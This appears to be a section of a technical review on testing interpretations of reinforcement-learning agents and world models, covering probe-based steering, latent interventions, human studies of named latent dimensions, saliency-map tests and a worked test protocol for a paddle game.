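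Researchers have found both persistence and recovery in agents that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and one wrong push can make the level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on the memory of a recurrent agent. For each square of the board, a probe predicted whether the agent would later push a box off it, and in which direction. Probes that received the memory did far better than probes that received only the board. The memory probes' predictions often formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues could steer the agent to form and carry out a different plan by altering the plan representations in its memory.

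In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), the effect of a similar intervention did not last. On a nearly empty level, the researchers used a probe for box directions to guide the agent's first four steps. The agent then computed a shorter path and left the imposed route. Someone who recorded only those four steps would have overestimated the effect.

### Sweeping a latent goal

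An inspector can relate a latent value to an eventual outcome by running many episodes from the same start and varying only that value. *Weakly-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Controllable Behavior* (2020) did this with a simulated robot arm that pushes an object across a table. The latent value is a goal that the policy receives alongside its observation, and it stays fixed throughout the episode.

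The encoder learns from comparisons between pairs of images, such as which of the two shows the door opened wider. A user then selects the dimensions relevant to the task, for example the object's two coordinates. In training, the agent picks a goal g in those dimensions and receives the reward

r = −‖e(s′) − g‖²,

where e(s′) is the encoder's code for the next observation, restricted to the same dimensions. The reward is highest when the new scene has the code that the goal specifies.

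After training, the researchers swept the goal over a grid that covered the range of codes in the dataset. For each goal, they ran the policy from the same starting positions of the object and gripper and plotted the object's path. Changing one goal dimension shifted the object's final position along one axis of the table. They also measured the correlation between each goal dimension and the object's final coordinate, and compared the results with those for SkewFit, a method that trains a VAE without labels and uses its codes as goals. For SkewFit, they swept the latent dimensions that correlated best with the object's true position. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals over five training runs.

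| Objects on the table | Coordinate | SkewFit | With comparison labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x | 0.94 ± 0.03 | 0.95 ± 0.03 |
| 1 | y | 0.66 ± 0.17 | 0.94 ± 0.04 |
| 2 | x | 0.59 ± 0.50 | 0.69 ± 0.37 |
| 2 | y | 0.44 ± 0.68 | 0.86 ± 0.05 |
| 3 | x | 0.44 ± 1.05 | 0.78 ± 0.11 |
| 3 | y | 0.38 ± 1.44 | 0.89 ± 0.01 |

The labelled method has the higher average in every row, but the intervals overlap in all of them except the y coordinate with one object. With three objects, SkewFit's intervals extend beyond the range of possible correlations on at least one side, so its runs must have differed greatly.

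Part of SkewFit's difficulty comes from its latent code. With three objects, the VAE's best dimensions had correlations of 0.12 and 0.15 with the object's true coordinates, so no single goal dimension specified where the object should go. The labelled encoder reached 0.96 and 0.92, but the correlations between goal and outcome were lower, at 0.78 and 0.89, which shows that a policy can control a coordinate less reliably than a latent dimension tracks it.

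Correlation also ignores scale. If the object always stopped halfway to its goal, the correlation would still be 1. The designers built in this alignment by rewarding the policy for bringing about whatever scene the goal described, so it is not a discovery about an ordinary agent. The sweep avoids the main problem with holding a dimension fixed, because this policy always received a constant goal in training. However, it does not show how the policy would respond if the encoder's output gave a different current position for the object.

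### Changing the state inside a world model

*What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) studies two world models trained on the Atari games Breakout and Pong. IRIS converts each frame into 16 discrete tokens and predicts the next tokens with a transformer. DIAMOND generates the next frame with a diffusion model. Zhang trained linear probes to predict positions from each model's internal activity over 10,000 frames per game. The table gives the best results for Breakout as R², which is 1 for perfect prediction, 0 for always guessing the average, and negative for anything worse.

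| Property | Raw pixels | IRIS | DIAMOND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, horizontal | −1.31 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Ball, vertical | −0.48 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Paddle | 0.999 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

IRIS and DIAMOND both make the ball's position much easier to read than it is in the pixels. In Pong, the scores for the ball were 0.97 for IRIS and 0.98 for DIAMOND. The paddle's score is less informative, because a linear probe can read the paddle's position directly from the pixels.

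To find out whether IRIS uses this information, Zhang shifted the hidden state h in its fifth layer during Breakout,

h′ = h + αw,

where w is the direction that the probe had learned, scaled to length 1, and α is the size of the shift. The change in the predicted tokens grew with α, with a correlation of about 0.97 for the ball's two coordinates and for the paddle. Zhang concludes that the model uses these representations.

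That conclusion needs more support. A larger shift in almost any direction should change the output more, and the results include no comparison with random directions of the same length. Zhang measured the KL divergence between the token predictions before and after the shift, which shows that they changed but not that the predicted ball moved the right way. At α = 40 the divergence was only 0.002 for the ball and 0.033 for the paddle. Zhang did not run the model forward from the shifted state, and reported no shift experiments for DIAMOND or Pong.

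Liu and Chen (2026) set a much harder test in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*. They changed a recurrent world model's state once, ran the model for 12 steps without observations, and compared the result with what a simulator produced after the corresponding physical change. The simulated world contains two discs that bounce off each other and the walls of a square arena. The model receives the discs' noisy positions and velocities as numbers and keeps a state of 192 numbers. The test involves no policy, and every action is zero.

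They first changed one disc's velocity along one axis in the observation itself, and subtracted the model's ordinary state from the state it reached after this altered observation. From 1,024 such differences they extracted the few directions that accounted for most of the variation. A linear formula then converted the current positions and velocities and the requested change into an amount c for each direction. The intervention is

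z* = z + Uc,

where z is the original state and the columns of U are the directions. One or two directions were not enough. Four was the smallest number that passed the tests in at least two of three development models.

Liu and Chen then repeated the same procedure without changes on three newly trained models, fitting separate directions for each. These are the shares of test cases that met all the criteria.

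| New model | No collision | Collision |
|---|---|---|
| First | 86.7% | 91.4% |
| Second | 100.0% | 92.2% |
| Third | 71.1% | 97.3% |

The third model failed the test on cases without a collision. The other two passed both tests, which satisfied the rule Liu and Chen had set in advance. Random changes of equal size failed in all three models. The directions and formula also worked for changes to both velocity components of a disc at once, although the fitting had used only single changes. For models trained in the same way, the median success rate on these double changes was 90.1%.

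The same approach failed for position. When Liu and Chen tried to move a disc by 0.05, 0.10 or 0.20, the intended change passed the basic accuracy test in all three development models, but so did a random change and no change at all, so passing was not evidence that the method worked. One likely reason is that a small shift in position stays small until a collision, while the effect of a velocity error grows with each step. The simulator's time step is 0.25, so a velocity difference of 0.2 puts a disc 0.6 from its original path after 12 steps. A tolerance suited to velocity changes could easily be too generous for a position shift of 0.05.

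### Directions that move as the model runs

Even in a perfectly disentangled code, a change to one dimension may spread to others over time. Suppose one dimension is an object's position x, another is its velocity v, and each time step adds v to x. If the inspector raises v by 1, then after one step both x and v differ by 1 from their values in the unchanged run. After three steps, x differs by 3 and v still differs by 1, so the velocity dimension accounts for 1/(3² + 1²), or 10%, of the squared difference.

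Chen and Liu (2026), in *Compact but Moving*, followed their four-direction changes through the two-disc model. At each step of the unaltered run, they calculated a matrix of derivatives describing how a small change in the current state would alter the next state. They multiplied the original four directions by these matrices in turn to find where the model carries them. They then measured how much of the squared difference between the altered and unaltered states lay within the original directions and how much within the transported ones. The ranges cover the median results for three models.

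| Steps after the change | Within the original directions | Within the transported directions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8–13.7% | 86.9–97.4% |
| 12 | 1.4–10.6% | 87.8–98.3% |

Most of this sudden departure must come from how the network represents and updates its state, because ordinary motion can't explain it. With a time step of 0.25, 94% of the difference in the simple position-and-velocity code would still be in the velocity dimension after one step.

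To check that the transported change still had the right effect, Chen and Liu added it to the unaltered state at a later step and ran the model from there. Across nine models, the median recovery for each model and type of test was between 74% and 103% of the original intervention's improvement in accuracy. An LSTM, a different recurrent network, gave similar results with six directions. However, Chen and Liu constructed the LSTM's initial change from the state it reached after the altered observation, so that test did not show that a formula could find the change by itself.

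The derivatives describe small changes, but the interventions were not small. When Chen and Liu used the derivatives at the unaltered state to predict an intervention's full effect on the next eight steps, the median error ranged from 19% to 116% of that effect. The transported directions also depend on the run, so an inspector could not reuse a single schedule of directions across runs.

These results are evidence against assigning a fixed meaning to each number in a recurrent state. Holding one number constant for 12 steps may change something different at each step. An encoder that processes every frame separately avoids this problem because it applies the same function each time, so b keeps its meaning.

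Zhang obtained the directions from probes, and Liu and Chen fitted them to differences between states without assigning a physical meaning to any of them, so neither set consisted of bottleneck coordinates. A model can predict accurately without axes that correspond to named quantities, for the same reasons that latent variables are hard to identify. The two-disc experiments show that altering a few numbers can change a model's predicted future. This is useful for intervention but doesn't establish what each number represents.

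### When the simulation returns to familiar states

A world model that runs without observations can also hide the effect of a change. Berger and colleagues examined the recurrent world model used in the Dreamer family of agents on four simulated control tasks. When they started it from unfamiliar states, its predictions tended to drift towards states that were common in training, even where the real environment would have done something else. This observation comes from plots of the latent trajectories, and they do not present it as definitive.

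An inspector could mistake this drift for skill. Suppose she places the ball far from the paddle in a world model trained on recordings of a good player. The model may bring the two back together within a few steps and then predict a catch, because the recordings rarely show them far apart. Berger and colleagues found that a world model can overestimate reward when the familiar states are also rewarding.

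Researchers often train several networks to predict the next latent state and treat disagreement between them as a sign of error, but this signal may miss errors. In this study, disagreement among five such networks revealed unfamiliar states at a single step. However, it shrank as the simulation returned to familiar states, even though the simulation was still far from the real environment.

*Saliency as causality*, an unfinished draft, describes an early attempt to trace an agent's behaviour through a simulation of this kind. The researchers trained a generative model to simulate CoinRun, with the agent's unchanged network inside the decoder, so that they could follow gradients back through both the agent and its surroundings. They also replaced the agent's internal direction for buzzsaws, which kill it, with its direction for boxes, which are safe to land on. They report that the agent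 then jumped onto buzzsaws much more often, but the draft has only placeholders for the statistics. Some simulated games also continued after the agent reached the coin.

The inspector can check the world model's result if she has access to the real game or simulator. She places the ball and paddle in the positions she chose, runs the agent, and compares each frame with the model's prediction. If the real ball stays where she put it while the predicted ball drifts towards the paddle, the predicted catch came from the model's error and not from the agent's play.

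## Testing whether people read the dimensions correctly

All these methods rely on a person to name each dimension, and the name can be wrong. In recordings of a skilled player, for example, one dimension may move the ball and paddle together. An inspector looking for the ball will probably call it "ball position" and overlook the paddle. The most visible change may also be irrelevant to the policy. If a dimension brightens the whole background and moves the ball by one pixel, it looks like a lighting dimension, even if the policy responds only to the ball.

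Published traversals can also mislead because researchers choose which ones to show. Suppose a dimension mixes several properties, but each anchor has a one-in-ten chance of producing a row of pictures in which only one property visibly changes. A researcher who tries ten anchors has a 65% chance of finding at least one such row, and a reader who sees only that row cannot tell that the other rows were muddled. Labeling the changed pixels with software, as Bairouk and colleagues did in their driving study, avoids the influence of people's expectations about the ball, but the labels also need checking.

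### Rebuilding a picture with sliders

Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, tested how well people understood a latent representation by having them use it. The participant sees two pictures decoded from randomly chosen codes and adjusts the first, using one slider per latent dimension, until it matches the second closely enough. The picture updates as she moves the sliders, and a number shows how well the two agree. After 30 seconds (45 for handwritten digits), she may skip to the next target. Someone who knows what each slider does should go straight to the right ones instead of experimenting.

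The study tests generative models and involves no agent. Two of its datasets, dSprites and Sinelines, each have five known factors, so Ross and colleagues could build a model whose sliders were the true factors. dSprites contains images of shapes, and Sinelines contains graphs of a straight line added to a sine wave. They compared this model with a VAE and with an ordinary autoencoder, which lacks the VAE's noise and its penalty for departing from a prior. For each dataset, 15 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, tried all three models. DCI, the encoder-based disentanglement score described earlier, has a maximum of 1.

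| Data | Model | DCI | Targets matched | Difficulty, 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Autoencoder | 0.14 | 15% | 6.9 |
| dSprites | VAE | 0.40 | 51% | 6.2 |
| dSprites | True factors | 1.00 | 75% | 4.2 |
| Sinelines | Autoencoder | 0.21 | 34% | 5.9 |
| Sinelines | VAE | 0.40 | 63% | 4.1 |
| Sinelines | True factors | 1.00 | 83% | 4.0 |

People matched more targets with the more disentangled models. The gap between the autoencoder and the true factors remained significant on both datasets after correcting for the study's 435 statistical tests. But even with the true factors, people missed between a sixth and a quarter of the targets, so a completion rate is hard to interpret without a reference model.

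Another 60 people took a quiz that was closer to reading an ordinary traversal. They saw a picture and judged whether one of its dimensions was low, medium or high, using either traversals or sets of example pictures as a guide. The quiz did not reliably distinguish between the models. With example pictures on Sinelines, participants even scored higher with the autoencoder (81%) than with the true factors (65%).

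A pilot in which three people talked through their reasoning partly explains this. They matched pictures by eye without working out what the dimension did. Some questions about the true factors were also nearly impossible, because a shape rotated by almost 0 degrees looks the same as one rotated by almost 360. When the traversal pictures ran from left to right, participants struggled to judge a shape's horizontal position, though they judged its vertical position almost perfectly. Ross and colleagues suggest that showing such changes over time may work better than showing them side by side.

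Handwritten digits have no known list of factors, so the MNIST experiment compared training methods instead. It had 105 participants, 15 for each combination of model and code length. The β-TCVAE, like FactorVAE, penalises dependence between dimensions. InfoGAN trains an image generator against a network trained to distinguish generated images from real ones. The semi-supervised model is a β-TCVAE with an extra control that is trained on labels and selects the digit.

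| Model | Dimensions | Targets matched | Difficulty, 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 5 | 38% | 5.6 |
| VAE | 5 | 40% | 5.9 |
| InfoGAN | 5 | 51% | 5.7 |
| β-TCVAE | 5 | 62% | 5.0 |
| Semi-supervised | 5 | 73% | 3.4 |
| Autoencoder | 10 | 35% | 5.3 |
| Semi-supervised | 10 | 71% | 4.4 |

Part of the semi-supervised model's lead must come from the digit control, since one click completes much of the task. But the table probably understates the gap at ten dimensions, because Ross and colleagues excluded anyone who matched none of the seven targets. That left 88% of the people who used the semi-supervised model but only 42% of those who used the autoencoder. At five dimensions, the difference in matches between these two models was not significant at the corrected threshold of 0.00011 (p = 0.0006), though the difference in total error over time was.

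People can match the target without understanding the dimensions. Participants who couldn't make sense of the sliders watched the agreement number and kept whatever raised it. One said this took so little thought that they could hold a conversation while doing it. A model that can produce only a few kinds of image might therefore score well because people find the answer by chance. Ross and colleagues doubt that this explains their results, since the true-factor model of Sinelines can reproduce every graph exactly and still had the highest score. People also improved with practice most consistently on the models they said they understood.

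### Whether people choose the same names

Ten students thought aloud while working through three of the MNIST models, and could type a name beside each slider. Half used models with five dimensions and half used models with ten. Of the five students who used the five-dimensional semi-supervised model, four gave the digit control a name such as "number" or "class", and all five described one continuous dimension as rotation or skew. The names for another dimension included "up", "widthish" and "paint white", which have little in common. Several names for the β-TCVAE's dimensions were pairs of digits, such as "6-7", presumably because the slider turned one digit into the other. No dimension of the autoencoder had more than one name.

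With ten dimensions, the students' rating of how well they understood the semi-supervised model fell from 3.6 to 2.4 out of 5. The researchers themselves judged which names were consistent, so the results are more reliable for comparing models than for estimating an exact rate of agreement.

When people disagree about what a dimension represents, that is useful evidence against its name. Their agreement only weakly supports the name, because people who look at the same decoded pictures will all miss whatever the decoder leaves out. Success with the sliders also doesn't show whether a policy uses the dimensions.

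### Changing the game to test an explanation

*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) tested explanations of game-playing agents by changing the games. The explanations came from saliency maps, importance maps like the one that had looked sensible for the faulty Pong agent. In a search of 90 papers, Atrey and colleagues found 46 claims about agents that relied on such maps. Of these, 40 proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only 3 came with more direct experimental evidence. Some could not be tested, such as the claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

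Atrey and colleagues recommend stating in each claim which objects are salient, what the agent has learned about them, and what behaviour should result. They trained agents on Breakout and the maze game Amidar, using versions that let a researcher set the position of every object. They then changed the game and checked whether the saliency maps changed as the claim implied.

In Breakout, the maps highlighted a tunnel through the bricks, which suggested that the agent was aiming the ball at it. If so, the highlight should have moved with the bricks when the researchers shifted them sideways. Instead, it became weaker when they shifted the bricks left and stronger when they shifted them right. Moving the ball and paddle left as well did not restore the original pattern. These results suggest that the agent had not learned to aim at tunnels wherever they appear, but it could still have learned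 to do so in one part of the screen.

In Amidar, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's character. The researchers froze the score, counted it down, reset it now and then, or replaced it with random numbers. The agent's reward changed in every case, usually because the agent died early, while the saliency of the score stayed much the same. The score therefore affected how the agent played, but the saliency maps did not show how much.

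The third claim was that enemies become more salient as they approach. Atrey and colleagues report no correlation between distance and saliency in a recording of 1,000 frames, although one of the five enemies had a correlation of −0.275, which was clearly different from zero. When they moved the enemies themselves, the correlation for that enemy was −0.028, so a relationship in recorded play can disappear once an experimenter controls the position.

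Like saliency maps, traversals can tempt a reader to draw a claim about behaviour from a suggestive picture, so they need the same kind of test. The count of 3 in 46 applies only to saliency maps. Traversals have an advantage if the inspector records the policy's response, because she has then changed the policy's actual input. Saliency methods blur or mask pixels, which can produce images that the game never would.

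Atrey and colleagues also warn about "fat-hand" interventions, which unintentionally change something else that matters. For example, traversing a dimension that mixes ball and paddle changes both, and moving the ball in the real game may also reset its speed.

### Choosing and testing on the same data

An inspector who searches many dimensions for a strong effect is likely to find one by chance. Suppose that none of 32 dimensions affects the action, but the measurements are noisy. If she tests each one independently at the usual 5% level, she has an 81% chance of at least one false positive. Retesting a falsely flagged dimension on the same frames would give the same result, but on new frames it would have only a 5% chance of testing positive again.

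Research on the CoinRun agents that ran past a displaced coin shows another way selection can mislead. *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) looked for important directions in an agent's internal activity and interpreted them using the frames that activated them most. On ordinary levels, one direction seemed to detect coins. *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021) repeated the analysis on levels with the coin in random places. Several directions now involved coins, often together with buzzsaws or coloured ground, and the coin generally no longer raised the agent's value estimate. *Empirical Observations* is a post that accompanies the paper *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021).

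Jacob Hilton, first author on the earlier work, commented on jbkjr and Langosco's post. He agreed about the agent's behaviour but noted that they had used the altered levels both to choose the directions and to measure how much each contributed to the value estimate. The coin direction might still have contributed, but too weakly to be chosen. Hilton suggested choosing directions on ordinary levels and measuring their contributions on altered ones. If the coin direction then contributed less, either the coin activated it less or the value estimate depended on it less.

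Hilton's comment also describes a feature named "Buzzsaw obstacle or platform" that often responded to platforms with no buzzsaws, although every example frame contained a buzzsaw. The examples were the most extreme cases, so they misrepresented ordinary ones. An inspector who names a latent dimension from the two ends of a traversal could make the same mistake.

### Recent studies with people

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked people to name an agent's latent dimensions from traversals and then checked the names. Human-participant tests of concept bottlenecks in agents also seem to be rare. In *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, Balloch (2024) complains that tests with people are rare in concept-bottleneck research generally, and in the disentanglement research that preceded it. His world model predicted its concepts with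 a mean accuracy of 91.9%, but that figure does not measure whether a person could use the concepts to anticipate the agent's actions.

The nearest recent example is *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026), which reduced frames of the maze game Ms. Pac-Man to 16 unnamed features and fitted a decision tree to the agent's actions. Fifty people answered four questions about which action the tree would choose, and the study measured their accuracy, response time and trust. Participants can answer correctly by comparing numbers with thresholds, without knowing what feature 13 represents, so the accuracy measures whether people can follow the tree. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that the features lack clear meanings. The printed questions use feature values in the thousands, whereas the thresholds in the paper's worked example are 0.81, 1.97 and 20.08, so it is unclear whether the participants used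 that tree.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) describes a randomised trial in which 37 people received explanations of an agent's failures and 33 did not. The trial was designed to compare how accurately the two groups recognised the causes of the failures, as well as their trust, satisfaction and mental effort. It tests whole explanations rather than the names of dimensions, but a test of names needs a similar control group.

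Studies of concept bottlenecks that don't involve agents have gone further in letting people change the concepts. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), lay participants with an accurate model mostly changed concepts to explore how it worked, while experts gave its predictions little weight. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) discusses an earlier study in which concept-based explanations improved people's performance in two game-like tasks. Those participants could not change the concepts and were not tested on predicting an agent's behavior.

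### A test protocol for the paddle game

Suppose the encoder has learned the code (d, p), where d = b − p is the ball's offset from the paddle and p is the paddle's position. The policy is then

action = tanh(3d).

A traversal of d slides the ball across the screen and leaves the paddle where it is. An inspector who uses only anchors with the paddle in the centre will probably name d "ball position". The name fits all her pictures, because d equals the ball position b when the paddle position p is zero.

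To test it, she first splits the recordings into two sets by episode, because splitting by frame would put nearly identical neighbouring frames in both. She names the dimension using the first set and writes down what this implies about the policy: "The paddle moves right when the ball is right of centre, and left when it is left of centre." She may not change the claim after that.

She then takes anchors from the second set, changes d, and predicts the direction of movement from each decoded picture before seeing the action.

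| Ball | Paddle | Prediction | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | right | −0.905 (left) |
| −0.5 | −1.5 | left | 0.995 (right) |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | right | 0.905 (right) |
| −1.0 | 0.5 | left | −1.000 (left) |

The claim fails in the first two rows. When the positions are independent standard normals, the claim gives the right direction in 75% of frames, which might look like a success because guessing would give 50%. In recordings of a skilled player, where the correlation between ball and paddle is 0.9, it is right in only 57%. The inspector learns most from frames where a rival name, such as "offset from the paddle", implies a different direction.

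Other people should repeat the predictions with only the written name to guide them. But anyone who has played such a game will guess that the paddle moves towards the ball, even if the name is bad. A control group without the name would reveal this. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026), in which people learned two robot policies and predicted actions in new environments, replaced mud with yellow squares and recharge stations with green hexagons so that participants could not rely on what they already believed about mud. The paddle game could likewise show two unfamiliar shapes. Including an agent that always returns to the centre would also expose people who guess from experience.

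The next step is to move the ball and paddle together in the real game, to test whether d tracks the ball's position or its offset from the paddle. Suppose both start in the centre and are moved 0.5 to the right. If d tracked the ball's position, it would rise by 0.5, and the inspector's claim implies that the paddle would then move right. In fact d stays at zero and the paddle stays still, so d tracks the offset. Moving only the ball 0.5 to the right also raises d by 0.5, but this can't distinguish the two readings because the position and the offset both rise by that amount.

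Finally, the inspector compares steps along d with steps of the same length in random directions in the code. From d = 0, a step of 0.5 along d changes the action by 0.905. In this two-dimensional code, a random step of that length changes it by 0.67 on average, because most directions have a large component along d. If the code had 32 dimensions and the policy used only d, the average would be about 0.20. The comparison shows how much the policy depends on d, but it can't test whether she has named d correctly, because the result is the same whatever she calls it.
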